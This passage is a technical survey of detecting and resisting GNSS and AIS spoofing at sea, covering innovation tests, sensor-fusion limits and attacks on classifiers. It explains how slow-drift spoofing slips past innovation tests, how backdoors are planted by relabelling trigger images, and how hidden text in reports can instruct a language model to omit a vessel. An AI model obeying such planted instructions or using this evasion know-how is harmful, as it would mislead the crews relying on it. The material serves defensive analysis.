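A receiver can also check the radio signal itself, apart from the message it carries. Satellite signals are weak and fairly steady when they reach the ship, so a sudden rise in strength is suspicious. The true signals usually still arrive alongside the counterfeit ones, and a receiver can search for this second, fainter set. Fernandez-Hernandez lists both checks among those in the Commission's test receiver. Neither is conclusive, because an opponent can match the expected power and ordinary interference can disturb the measurements.

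The direction a signal arrives from is harder to fake, and a ship can check it with two antennas mounted half a wavelength apart, or about 9.5 centimetres for Galileo's main civilian signal. The signal's phase differs between the antennas by 180° × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the signal's direction and the line through the antennas. The difference is half a cycle for a signal arriving along that line and zero for one arriving from the side. Real satellites are scattered across the sky, so their signals give a range of values, while a spoofer with one antenna gives the same value for every satellite it imitates. Raymaker and colleagues include filtering by angle of arrival among the established defences, but they also cite research on spoofers that use several transmitters, which would weaken the test.

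An AIS transmitter's hardware can provide evidence of its identity. Small imperfections in the oscillator and amplifier leave a pattern on every transmission that editing the message does not remove. Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS*, recorded ships in the Bosphorus and trained a neural network on the patterns of 35. At least ten days later, they tested whether it could detect ships that were not among the 35.

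A single transmission carries too little evidence, so the detector keeps a running total. For each transmission, it adds ln(0.095/p) to the total, where p is the share of known-good transmissions that looked even less typical. The total cannot fall below zero. An ordinary transmission with p = 0.5 lowers it by 1.7, and an odd one with p = 0.01 raises it by 2.3. The alarm sounds when the total crosses a threshold. With thresholds set to give 5 per cent false alarms, the running total caught 85 per cent of the unknown ships' test runs, compared with 66 per cent for a detector that judged transmissions singly. Half the alarms for unknown ships came within about 16 transmissions, which takes between half a minute and three minutes at normal reporting rates.

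A threshold that gave 5 per cent false alarms at the start gave 20.9 per cent ten days later, because the genuine signals had changed. Resetting it using the first few hours of new traffic from known ships reduced false alarms to 5.3 per cent, with 88.8 per cent detection. But an opponent who transmits during those hours contaminates the reference data and raises the threshold.

One experiment examined whether a receiver could detect a known ship using another known ship's identity. Checking only whether the transmitter was familiar did no better than chance. Comparing each transmission with the pattern of the ship it claimed to come from worked much better, and false claims scored as worse matches than genuine ones about 99 per cent of the time. The data came from one receiver over 13 days, and nobody tried to imitate another transmitter's pattern. The comparison also checks only identity,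 so a real ship that reports a spoofed position passes.

### The innovation test

The most general check compares each new measurement with a prediction. Engineers call the difference the innovation, and tracking software already computes it to update a track.

1. Predict the next position from the track's last position, course and speed.
2. Take the new measurement.
3. Subtract the prediction from the measurement. The result is the innovation, ν.
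4. Divide by the expected spread. In full, the score is d² = νᵀS⁻¹ν, where the matrix S combines the uncertainty of the prediction with that of the measurement. If the spread is σ in both directions and the errors are independent, this becomes d² = (νx² + νy²)/σ².
5. Compare the score with a threshold. For normally distributed errors on two axes, the chance of exceeding a threshold T is e^(−T/2), so one false alarm in 1,000 tests requires T = 2 ln 1,000, or 13.8.

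Suppose the expected spread is 20 metres on each axis and a reported position jumps 80 metres east of its prediction. The score is (80/20)² = 16, which is above 13.8, so the software flags the report. A 60-metre jump scores 9 and passes. The software flags only jumps larger than about 74 metres.

If the false position instead moves only 2 metres further from the truth at each update, and the filter has absorbed the earlier error, each step scores (2/20)² = 0.01. Real filters lag a little, so their scores are higher. A filter that corrects its position by a fifth of each innovation, and doesn't estimate speed, settles at an innovation of 10 metres and a score of 0.25, still far below the threshold. With an update every ten seconds, the false position is 720 metres out after an hour. The drift is 0.4 knots, which a navigator could easily put down to a current.

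Adding up many small innovations, as Abdul Razak and colleagues do with radio patterns, can expose the drift in a simple filter like this one, because the innovations all point in the same direction. This works much less well on a filter that also estimates speed, because such a filter soon treats the drift as part of the ship's motion and its innovations shrink towards zero. The innovations then contain almost no evidence of the error, so lowering the threshold will not reveal it.

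The expected spread also grows while the signal is lost, because the prediction gets older. If the spread reaches 100 metres, a false position 300 metres away scores 9 and passes. Jamming followed by spoofing therefore makes the innovation test weakest when the false signal appears. A filter that restarts from the first new position has no prediction to compare that position with.

Many receivers run a related check on the satellites. The distance to a fifth satellite should agree with the position computed from the other four. This check works well when one satellite is faulty, but a spoofer that imitates all of them can make every distance agree with the same false position. DNV's *IMO Sub-Committee on Navigation, Communications, Search and Rescue* describes plans to start work in 2026 on an advanced version for ships, which should help more with faults than with a competent spoofer.

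Analysts who watch ships from a distance have to use much coarser limits. Raymaker and colleagues, for example, chose 5 kilometres. After they removed positions on land and impossible speeds, only 0.3 per cent of the remaining differences exceeded that limit. They argue that a limit of one or two kilometres would mainly have added false alarms.

### Telling interference from faults

A jump in an AIS track may come from spoofing, two or more ships using the same identity number, a late message or a broken receiver. Two 2026 studies tried to separate these causes. Both counted an anomaly as possible interference only if several ships in the same area shared it, as Raymaker and colleagues did.

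Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026), in *SeaSpoofFinder*, collected reports from coastal stations from mid-December 2025 to mid-February 2026. They chose a data provider that filters as little as possible, because some providers delete the implausible positions an analyst wants to see. Their software first finds jumps in position that are too long and too fast. It then discards reports with a placeholder identity, such as a number ending in six zeros, a zero coordinate or an invalid time. It also discards jumps that run almost exactly north–south or east–west, since an error in a single coordinate can cause them.

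In the second stage, the reported positions of at least two ships must jump from the same area, typically within 10 kilometres of each other, to nearly the same point, typically within 10 metres. A single spoofer can cause this, but unrelated faults should rarely match so closely. Events that passed both stages recurred around Kaliningrad, St Petersburg, Murmansk, the Black Sea and Haifa. A rare event in Moscow apparently involved boats on the river.

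The software also flagged Amsterdam nearly every day, probably wrongly. Some ships' reported positions briefly jump back to the port they left, and when this happens to several ships from one busy port, the second stage treats them as targets of the same spoofer. The shape of the tracks helped with some doubtful cases. Near Kaliningrad several ships shared the same smooth circles, while near Haifa single ships traced irregular ones, which looked more like fishing or manoeuvring than spoofing. The researchers give no error rates and recommend that a person review the output.

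Park, Cho and Son (2026), in *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring*, examined about 966 million messages from 37,460 ships in Korean waters in November and December 2024. They removed communication faults before looking for interference. If one identity number appeared on two smooth tracks in different places at the same time, they concluded that two ships were sharing it, unless several identity numbers in the same area split this way together, which spoofing could cause.

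To handle late messages, the software also removed exact repeats from moving ships but kept those from slow or stationary ones, in case spoofing had frozen their positions. In one example, a ship moving at 7.1 metres a second appeared to send the same position, speed and course again 57 seconds later. It had travelled about 400 metres by then, so a naive tracker would have shown it jumping backwards. Stale repeats appeared in the data from 12,709 ships, a third of the total.

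The researchers then predicted each ship's movement with two models, one for straight courses and one for turns, and flagged any jump that implied a speed above 30 metres a second. To detect jamming, they looked for gaps in a ship's messages at least three times as long as its usual reporting interval. They grouped the results by place and time and kept a group only if it affected several ships and at least 60 per cent of those in the area. They also checked that messages from other areas were still arriving, since a failure in the receiving network would cut off messages from all ships.

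| | Ships with at least one warning sign | Ships left in shared events | Shared events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible jumps | 5,242 | 134 | 48 |
| Unusual silences | 24,420 | 340 | 98 |

Seventy-six ships with persistent faults produced 86 per cent of the implausible positions. Events that looked like spoofing accounted for 424 positions out of about a million. Treating every raw jump in position as an attack would therefore have mistaken equipment faults for attacks in most cases.

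The evidence for the surviving events varies in strength. On 26 December, signals from five ships southwest of Jeju disappeared together for 16 minutes while those from 356 others within about 150 kilometres were still received, which is good evidence of a local cause. The spoofing example is weaker. The reported positions of two ships within about two kilometres of each other repeatedly jumped some 200 metres in a second, but a third ship nearby was unaffected, and the researchers admit that a shared reception problem could have caused the jumps. South Korea's military had announced GPS jamming that November, so there was real interference to find, but no record links it to particular events. Park and colleagues also could not calculate how many of their detections were right or how many attacks they missed.

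Both methods discard anomalies that affect only one ship. This makes sense for mapping interference along a coast, but it means the methods don't help a frigate that is sailing alone or that an opponent has singled out.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of false contacts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine ones. Among 1,000 contacts with one false, it can be expected to raise 0.95 correct alarms and about 10 wrong ones. Only about 9 per cent of its alarms are right. If 200 of the 1,000 contacts are false, the same detector raises 190 correct alarms and 8 wrong ones, and 96 per cent are right. The general formula is

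P(false contact | alarm) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of contacts that are false, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Nothing about the detector has changed between the two cases, only the waters in which the ship is using it.

A fixed threshold therefore cannot suit both peacetime and a spoofing campaign. The trade-off measured by Abdul Razak and colleagues makes a useful illustration. Tuned for 1, 2 or 5 per cent false alarms, their detector caught 64, 74 or 85 per cent of unknown transmitters. Applied to 1,000 contacts, those rates give:

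| False-alarm rate | One false contact: caught | One false contact: wrong alarms | 200 false contacts: caught | 200 false contacts: wrong alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | 10 | 127 | 8 |
| 2% | 0.7 | 20 | 148 | 16 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 50 | 171 | 40 |

In quiet waters, moving from the strictest setting to the loosest adds about 185 false alarms for each extra false contact caught. During the campaign, the same change catches 43 more false contacts and adds 32 false alarms, which most captains would accept. More generally, a crew should act when the odds that a contact is false, given the test result, exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. When false contacts rise from 1 in 1,000 to 200 in 1,000, the starting odds rise about 250-fold, so the crew can act on much weaker evidence.

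The number of false alarms depends on how often a ship tests its tracks as well as how many it follows. At a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 tests, a ship that follows 200 tracks and tests each every ten seconds can expect 72 false alarms an hour. The system is useless if these lead the crew to ignore it. Designers reduce false alarms by requiring several suspicious results in a row, which delays the warning.

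Choosing the setting requires an estimate of the threat. Outside warnings and reports from other ships are a better basis for that estimate than the detector's own alarms, which may have increased because the threshold is out of date, as happened in the Bosphorus, or because an opponent is triggering them to make the crew raise the threshold. Regional spoofing also varies sharply between areas, with hardly any false positions in one and nearly all positions false in the next, so a single setting for the whole ocean would be wrong almost everywhere.

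### What an alarm leaves unanswered

A correct alarm shows that a report is wrong but does not provide the correct one. After an 80-metre jump, the software can reject the new position and continue from its prediction, which may work for a few minutes. After a slow drift, this fails because the last position that passed the test was already false. Winkel and colleagues could see that the reported positions of ships in the Black Sea had jumped to false locations near Novorossiysk, but could not establish where the ships were. Similarly, a failed signature on an AIS message shows only that the claimed sender did not sign it.

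Finding out who was responsible takes another kind of evidence. An AIS report contains the position that a receiver computed but no information about the signal that misled it. Raymaker and colleagues therefore cannot locate transmitters from their data or say who ran them, and they treat their political explanations as hypotheses. A ship that measures a signal's direction can get a bearing on the transmitter, and two such ships can estimate its location, but this does not establish who operates it or whom it was meant to affect. The purpose may also be unclear. Near St Petersburg, reported positions often jumped about 50 kilometres, which no attentive navigator would believe, and Winkel and colleagues suspect that the aim there was to make satellite navigation unusable. The officer of the watch needs a position to steer by before the next turn and cannot wait for an investigation that may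 take weeks.

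## When several sources can check one another

When a crew reject a false report, another source may be able to supply the missing information. If the frigate's crew distrust a contact's AIS position, they can compare it with the radar echo, the camera picture and the track from another ship. The argument for doing so has three premises.

1. The sources observe the same thing.
2. They fail independently, so whatever corrupts one leaves the others alone.
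3. An attacker cannot falsify most of them in a consistent way.

If all three hold, a false report will disagree with the rest, and the crew can accept the position on which most sources agree.

Two sensors pointed at the same ship may measure different things, which limits how well they can check each other. Suppose a camera measures bearing to within 0.1 degrees and a radar to within 1 degree, but only the radar measures range. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) sets out a way to calculate how much of the information about each quantity comes from each sensor. If the sensors' errors are independent, each one's share is proportional to the inverse of its squared error. The camera therefore supplies about 99 per cent of the information about bearing and none about range. It can expose a false radar bearing, but not a radar range that is two miles out.

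### The majority condition

Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, worked out when a system can recover the truth even if an attacker feeds arbitrary values into some of its sensors. If the attacker controls *s* sensors, recovery is guaranteed only if the remaining sensors would still determine the truth after any 2*s* sensors were removed. No calculation can therefore guarantee the right answer unless there are more than twice as many sensors as corrupted ones, which means at least three sensors to withstand one corrupted sensor and at least five to withstand two.

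To prove this, suppose two positions, x and y, could each explain the readings of p sources if at most s of them are false. At most s sources contradict x and at most s contradict y, so at least p − 2s agree with both. If those sources are enough to determine a position, x and y must be the same. Otherwise, an attacker can choose readings that make a wrong position fit as well as the right one.

A crew therefore cannot simply count sources. Suppose the radar puts a contact 4 miles away, the contact's AIS report puts it at 6 miles on the same bearing, and the camera shows a ship on that bearing. Even if at most one of these sources is false, the crew cannot tell which range is right, because the camera hardly measures range. In images from the navigation aid *NavEYE*, whose camera stands 12.5 metres above the water, ships 4 and 6 miles away appear less than one pixel apart vertically. A series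 of bearings taken while the frigate manoeuvres could eventually show which range is right, if the contact holds its course.

Detecting a disagreement takes fewer sources than resolving it. If two sources both measure range and disagree, the crew knows that one is wrong. That may be enough if they have time to slow down and investigate, but they need a third source if they have to act on a position immediately.

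The theorem also assumes that the honest sensors have no measurement error, that the attacker holds the same sensors throughout, and that the defender knows the largest number the attacker could hold. A ship cannot count on any of these. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) likewise gives the condition as necessary and sufficient only when there is no noise. When measurements contain ordinary errors, a small false displacement can be hidden among them, just as it can pass the innovation test. *How to Secure Distributed Filters Under Sensor Attacks* (2020) extends the condition to networks of sensors, but in a stricter form in which the remaining sensors must determine the answer from a single round of measurements. Under that stricter condition, the frigate could not rely on its series of camera bearings.

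The hardest of these requirements is knowing how many sources an attacker could control. A crew may reasonably assume that an opponent has corrupted only one thing, but that one thing may feed several sources.

### Several sources, one receiver

Suppose each source has a 0.1 probability of being false. With three independent sources, the probability that at least two are false is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3 × 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.001 = 0.028

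or 2.8 per cent. Now let two of the three take their position from one GNSS receiver. Whenever that receiver is wrong, two sources out of three are wrong, whatever the third one reports. The majority is false 10 per cent of the time, no better than a single source.

| Arrangement | Probability that most sources are false |
|---|---|
| One source | 10% |
| Three, all independent | 2.8% |
| Three, two sharing a receiver | 10% |
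| Five, all independent | 0.9% |
| Five, two sharing a receiver | 2.8% |
| Five, three sharing a receiver | 10% |

A majority vote among five sources, two of which share a receiver, is exactly as reliable as a vote among three independent sources, whatever the probability p that a source is false. Adding sources also cannot reduce the risk of a false majority below the risk of an event that falsifies them all. If there is a 2 per cent chance that an intruder falsifies every sensor's data through a shared network, the chance of a false majority is at least 2 per cent, even with fifty sensors.

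These figures overstate the risk from accidents and understate the risk from attacks. When two of three sensors break down separately, they usually give different wrong positions, so the crew see three conflicting positions and know that something is wrong. But if two sources share a receiver, an error in it can give both the same wrong position. An opponent can also choose which sources to attack, and one who falsifies a contact's AIS report has a reason to falsify its radar echo too. Sources that failed independently in peacetime may therefore fail together in wartime.

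Ships contain many shared dependencies of this kind.

| Shared item | Sources that depend on it | Effect of a false value |
|---|---|---|
| Own ship's GNSS position | Ranges and bearings calculated from AIS reports and from other ships' tracks | Both kinds of contact shift by the same amount relative to the ship |
| GNSS time | Time stamps on radar, AIS and data-link measurements | Software compares positions from different moments; a one-second error moves a 600-knot aircraft about 300 metres |
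| Gyrocompass heading | Radar and camera bearings, once converted to true bearings | Both rotate by the same angle and go on agreeing |
| GNSS signals in the area | Own position and the AIS positions of ships nearby | One transmitter can mislead all of them |
| Ship's network and display computer | Every sensor shown on it | One intruder can alter several feeds |

International safety rules address part of this problem. Wright explains that when one part of an integrated bridge system fails, the rules require an alarm to sound and the other parts to keep working. False values from a working sensor don't trigger this alarm, and the errors can spread through the connected systems. Wright also describes the US Navy's plan for a networked combat system that would let a commander pair any sensor in the fleet with any weapon. He warns that the same connections could give hackers a route to the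 sensors. The plan would give each ship more sources, but those sources would be less independent of one another.

### Ships that drift together

Raymaker and colleagues treated a displacement shared by many ships as evidence of spoofing. But a navigator who compares positions with nearby ships could take the same displacement as confirmation that the positions are correct.

Comparing ships' reported positions with radar exposes some kinds of spoofing but not others. If spoofing makes every receiver compute the same position, two ships that radar shows a mile apart will report being in the same place, which reveals the error at once. A more capable attack shifts every reported position by the same distance in the same direction. This leaves the distances between ships unchanged, so they still agree with the radar.

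Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, simulated this attack on groups of drones that check their GNSS positions against the measured distances between them. One such check, set to a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, flagged 1 of 60 attacks. It did no better than chance, and changing its threshold would not have helped, because the shift does not change the quantities the check compares.

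The remedy is what Park and Yoo call an anchor, a position estimate that does not come from GNSS, such as a camera fix on a known landmark. In one set of simulations, a slow attack moved eight drones about 10 metres off course. Four of them had anchors, which the researchers combined with the measured distances to locate the other four with a median error of 0.39 metres.

The majority condition then applies to the anchors. To withstand f false anchors, the method needs at least 2f + 1 in total, including at least three honest ones that do not lie in a straight line. The typical error was 0.31 metres with a quarter of the anchors compromised and 2.27 metres with half compromised. Shared errors undermine anchors as they do other sources. At a 10 per cent rate of common failure, the share of attacks detected fell from 100 to 17 per cent. Very slow attacks can also escape detection if the anchor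 drifts. In the simulations, the slowest detectable attack moved at about 2.7 times the anchor's drift rate plus 1.3 centimetres a second.

All of this was simulated in software, without radio signals or real drones, and the numbers would differ at sea. But the cancellation is simple arithmetic and applies equally to a convoy. Ships near a coast can use radar ranges to charted headlands as fixed reference points. In mid-ocean they have fewer options, and comparing GNSS positions with one another cannot replace those reference points.

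### A report that comes back

A force that shares tracks can mistake one observation for several. Suppose the frigate's radar locates a contact with a standard error of 200 metres, and the frigate sends the track to a second ship that cannot detect the contact itself. The second ship relays the track, which reaches the frigate as another ship's report. Software that assumes the two reports are independent combines them by the usual rule,

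1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂

where P₁ and P₂ are the squared errors of the two reports and P is that of the result. As the two are equal, the squared error halves and the stated error falls from 200 metres to 141. If the frigate sends out the new estimate and it returns in the same way, the figure falls to 100 metres. After ten circuits it is about 6 metres, although nobody has measured anything since the first echo. Li (2026), in *State Estimation*, gives a similar example in which two agents keep exchanging one estimate until their stated uncertainty approaches zero, and likens it to a rumour that comes to seem true.

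This false precision makes a wrong track hard to correct. If the frigate takes a fresh radar measurement with an error of 200 metres, the software compares it with a track supposedly accurate to 6 metres and gives the measurement about a thousandth of the track's weight. One false report that circulates long enough could therefore outweigh a true observation.

A cautious method called covariance intersection avoids this by sharing out the weight between the reports:

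1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂, with w between 0 and 1.

In an example from Graf, two estimates each have a squared error of 1. The usual rule for combining them gives 0.5, while covariance intersection gives 1, so there is no gain in precision. With covariance intersection, a report that keeps returning therefore doesn't make the track look more precise.

The method can still improve accuracy when two ships see a contact from different angles. Suppose one ship's error is 100 metres north–south and 300 metres east–west, and the other's is the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives an error of 134 metres in each direction. The usual rule gives 95 metres, which would be correct if the ships' errors were independent. Covariance intersection gives a larger error because it doesn't assume independence.

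*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that units exchange innovations where possible, because these overlap less than complete estimates do, and use covariance intersection as a fallback. It also recommends checking whether the innovations are as large as the stated uncertainty implies. For a position on two axes, the score used in the innovation test should average about 2. A persistently higher average means that the software understates its uncertainty, perhaps because somebody overlooked a shared source. Designers can also label each report with the sensor and time of the original measurement, so that the frigate's software can recognise its own data when another unit sends it back.

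*Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) reports that methods for combining estimates are mature when nothing is known about how their errors are related, but that partial knowledge is still an active research area. Crews using naval data links often have such partial knowledge, since they know some but not all of the routes by which a track could have reached them.

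None of these methods corrects a false report. Covariance intersection keeps the frigate's estimate of a false track from looking too certain, but the track stays in the wrong place. People can also count one source several times without any software. Several tracking sites showed the phantom tanker *Khat Shekan*. If they bought their data from the same supplier, an analyst who treated them as separate sightings would have counted the same message more than once.

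### The Plymouth experiment

The fullest maritime test of the argument comes from the University of Plymouth. In *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) built a system that compares radar, AIS and camera detections. They tested it with data from the *Bauza*, an uncrewed surface vessel whose screens they recorded on several days between 2022 and 2024 in a trials area off Plymouth. The system is meant to help an operator ashore, who has a poorer view of the vessel's surroundings than a crew aboard would.

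For each moment of a voyage, the system puts the radar display, the AIS display and the camera picture into one image. Three copies of a standard object-detection program, each trained for one kind of display, search this image for contacts and give each detection a confidence between 0 and 1. Three checks then raise or lower that confidence.

- **Multisensor validation** looks for a matching detection on the other sensors where there ought to be one. A large ship within radar range should produce an echo.
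- **Position validation** converts the detections to a common set of coordinates and tests whether they lie close enough together, allowing for errors in the conversion.
- **Metadata validation** compares the length and width in the AIS report with the size of the radar echo. A trained classifier decides whether the two could belong to the same vessel.

Each check k adds a fixed amount δₖ to the confidence in a contact if the contact passes, and subtracts the same amount if it fails. The system shows the resulting confidence to the operator and does not delete doubtful contacts.

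The researchers discuss a deception that combines a false AIS report of an oil tanker with a buoy placed to give a radar echo at the reported position. Suppose the AIS detection starts with a confidence of 0.8 and each check changes it by 0.3, the paper's example value. Both sensors show an object and the positions match, but the echo is too small for a tanker. Confidence has to stay between 0 and 1, so the result depends on when the software applies that limit.

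| | Limit applied after each check | Limit applied once, at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Starting confidence | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Passes multisensor validation (+0.3) | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Passes position validation (+0.3) | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Fails metadata validation (−0.3) | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Final confidence | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The paper's step-by-step algorithm applies the limit after each check, while its summary formula applies it once. The order of the checks also matters in the step-by-step version, because failing on size first and then passing the other two would give 1.0. With equal adjustments, both versions leave the operator fairly confident that a buoy is a tanker, since two passes outweigh one failure. Developers can choose the adjustments, and a much larger penalty for a size mismatch would fix this particular case.

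The researchers ran four experiments and scored the results by mean squared error, where lower is better. This is the average squared difference between the confidence and the truth, which is 1 for a real contact and 0 for a false one.

| Test | Separate models | Combined system | Best other defence tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 0.171 | 0.121 | |
| Image perturbations | 0.499 | 0.323 | 0.195 (JPEG compression) |
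| Patches aimed at the camera model | 0.254 | 0.000 | 0.199 (training on patches) |
| One spoofed contact | 0.513 | 0.000 | |
| Three spoofed contacts | 0.645 | 0.514 | |
| Five spoofed contacts | 0.622 | 0.444 | |

On 300 clean scenes, the combined system did better on average than the separate models, because real ships often appear on more than one sensor and a match raises the system's confidence in them. Its errors also varied more, as one would expect from a design that lowers confidence in any vessel that fails the checks, even a real one. A small boat with no AIS and a weak echo could fail them, and in wartime that boat could be the one that matters most.

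In the perturbation test, a search program made many small changes to the pixels of the combined image and kept those that raised the AIS and radar models' confidence in ships that did not exist. Combining the sources cut the error by 35 per cent. Compressing the image as an ordinary JPEG file, a simpler defence that blurs away fine changes, cut it by 61 per cent. Walter and colleagues reasonably object that compression can also erase small, distant vessels and that attackers can design changes to survive it.

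Fusion probably had the weaker result because all three models read the same image, so an attacker who altered it could affect the AIS and radar models together. Feeding each model directly from its own sensor would remove this weakness on a ship, but the sensors would still share a GNSS receiver and network.

The two scores of zero come from tests in which only one source was false. The patches were printed-style patterns that made the camera model detect ships, but no radar echo or AIS report supported those detections. A single spoofed AIS or radar contact also had no support from the other sources. The false source was outnumbered in both cases, and the system rejected every false contact.

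The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 100 per cent for spoofing, applies only to the single contact. The reduction was 20 per cent with three spoofed contacts and 29 per cent with five. Average confidence in a false contact was still 0.69 with three and 0.64 with five, compared with 0.80 and 0.78 for the separate models, so an operator would have had little reason for doubt. Walter and colleagues argue that additional contacts give the checks more information. That fits the improvement from three contacts to five, but not the much larger deterioration from one to three. A more likely reason is that false AIS and radar contacts sometimes fell close enough together to confirm each other.

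The statistical tests leave little doubt that the systems performed differently on these samples, but all the data came from one vessel in one stretch of water, so the tests cannot show how either system would perform elsewhere. The spoofing experiment added false signals to recorded scenes rather than transmitting them by radio. None of the four experiments falsified the *Bauza*'s own GNSS position. The researchers also left poisoning, the corruption of a model's training data, out of the study. They think their checks would help against it, which is plausible if only one model is affected.

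The additional checking increased the processing time for each image from 0.098 seconds with the separate models to 0.278 seconds with the combined system, in unoptimised software. That delay is harmless for a slow merchant ship. The researchers note that an attacker might try to overload the comparison with large numbers of contacts, a problem they also left for later work.

### Fusion that relies on one source

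No one seems to have independently repeated the Plymouth test yet. The most similar recent experiment involving attacks concerns cars. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) corrupted one sensor at a time in recorded driving scenes to test five programs that combine camera and radar data.

Strong vertical blurring of the camera images raised one program's average error in estimating distance fivefold, even though the radar data were intact. When the researchers instead deleted 70 per cent of the radar points, the error rose by less than 3 per cent. This small rise mostly reflects how little the program used the radar, not good resistance to radar attacks. Object-detection programs generally propose objects from the camera image first and keep only the radar points that match, so an object that appears on radar alone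 is unlikely to be reported. Zhou and colleagues conclude that combining sensors does not by itself make a system robust.

Blurring is cruder than a forged contact, and car radar gives much sparser data than a ship's. Still, the same imbalance appears in a maritime system. *NavEYE* combines AIS and radar positions by weighting each according to its expected error. Its designers wanted it to rely more on radar at short range and more on AIS at long range. With the values they published, however, AIS receives at least 99.98 per cent of the weight at every range:

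8.1 × 10⁻⁵ / (8.1 × 10⁻⁵ + 1.0 × 10⁻⁸) = 0.9999

where the first number is the radar's smallest squared error and the second is that of AIS.

The system first checks whether an AIS report and a radar echo belong to the same ship. It accepts a latitude difference of up to 0.015 degrees, about 1.7 kilometres, if speed, course and longitude agree. A false AIS position 1.6 kilometres north of the real ship could therefore pass as a match, and the combined track would shift almost all the way to the false position. The operator would see a contact apparently confirmed by two sensors at a position where the radar had detected nothing.

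*NavEYE* aims to improve accuracy and does not test its method against attacks. The study used 135 minutes of data from a voyage near Zhoushan in China and compared the combined tracks with a GPS logger carried by a ferry. The ferry's AIS position also came from satellite navigation, so the reference and one of the two sources under test relied on the same system. If somebody had spoofed GNSS in the area, both could have shifted together and the test might have recorded a small error. An attack trial would need a reference that does not use satellites, such as measurements from surveyed points on shore.

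Giving radar more weight would limit how far a false AIS report could move the track. It would also make tracks less accurate on ordinary days, when AIS positions are usually closer to the truth than radar ones.

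## Tampered models and poisoned data

*NavEYE*'s weighting favoured false AIS positions unintentionally, but an opponent who can change a model or its training data could cause such errors on purpose. The frigate's radar, camera and receivers would all give accurate readings, and every signature check would succeed, but the display would label an attack boat as a fishing boat.

The part at risk is often a classifier, a program that assigns each contact to a class such as "tanker" or "fishing boat". Its developers supply thousands of labelled examples. A training program then adjusts the classifier's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, until the answers match the labels. The developers never write down a rule for recognising a fishing boat, so an inspector can't find a false rule by reading the file of weights.

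### Where an opponent can interfere

Developers collect and label data, train a model on it, store and deliver the model file, and install it on a ship, where the model processes live data. An opponent can interfere at each stage.

| Stage | What the opponent changes | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and labelling data | The examples from which the model learns | Poisoning |
| Training, storage and delivery | The model's weights or the software around it | Altered weights or software |
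| Use with sensors | The appearance of a real object | Evasion |
| Use with documents | Reports that a language model reads | False or hostile text |

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The table has no row for backdoors because an opponent can create one either by poisoning the training examples or by editing the weights directly. Poisoning can also do harm without a backdoor, for instance by making a model worse at recognising one type of missile.

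An evasion attack gives a model misleading input without altering the model itself. Samuel White, a legal researcher at the National University of Singapore, compares evasion to camouflage in *Poisoned Wells Before The War* (Articles of War, 2026). He expects opponents to poison data and alter algorithms mainly in peacetime, long before anyone uses the model in combat.

Some decision support systems now include language models that can search and summarise stored reports, so false or hostile text in those reports can affect their answers. A false report that a tanker is in dry dock could lead the model to dismiss a sighting of that tanker. Hostile text is an instruction to the model hidden in a document, such as a line telling it to leave one vessel out of its summary. The model may treat that line as a genuine instruction because it receives both its instructions and the documents as text.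 Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS, 2026) warns that the person who relies on the answer may never see the manipulated source.

### Fooling a sound model

In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) tested evasion against a camera system for defending ports from explosive uncrewed boats. Reifschneider designed printable hull patches to mislead the system and applied them digitally to photographs. In up to 29 per cent of attempts, the patches hid a boat that the system had previously detected. They worked less often when their designer knew less about the system. None of the 420 configurations made the system relabel a hostile boat as harmless.

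These figures come from software tests, which did not include a patched boat on the water. The data set also contained only 300 labelled examples of uncrewed attack craft, so a system with better training data might give different results. Attackers can use simpler disguises that require no knowledge of the camera's software. Houthi forces, for example, have used fishing boats as camouflage and put dummies aboard attack craft.

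A ship may also receive reports based on overhead images. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation*, improved the success rate of patches against ship detection in overhead photographs. The attack in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) targets images from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from many echoes. It made a detection program miss targets, report objects that did not exist and assign lower confidence to real ones.

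### Why a perfect test score can miss a backdoor

Suppose a navy tests a ship classifier on 3,000 photographs and it labels every one correctly. By a standard statistical rule, the navy can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. But this applies only to contacts like those in the photographs. If *q* is the share of images that contain a trigger, *e₀* the error rate without it and *e₁* the error rate with it, the overall error rate is

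E = (1 − q)e₀ + qe₁

None of the test photographs contains the trigger, so q is zero and the test measures only e₀. An opponent who displays the trigger on an attack boat raises q to 1 for that boat, and the error rate becomes e₁, which may be close to 100 per cent. The navy would learn nothing about e₁ by adding another 10,000 clean photographs.

An attacker typically plants a backdoor in a classifier by adding a distinctive pattern to a small number of training images from one class and labelling them as another, according to *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019). The classifier learns to assign images with the pattern to that other class and to classify other images normally. In one set of image classifiers in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019), the pattern caused the intended misclassification 97.8 per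 cent of the time, while accuracy on ordinary test images was 91.3 per cent. The survey *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) reports that researchers have also planted backdoors in satellite-image classifiers.

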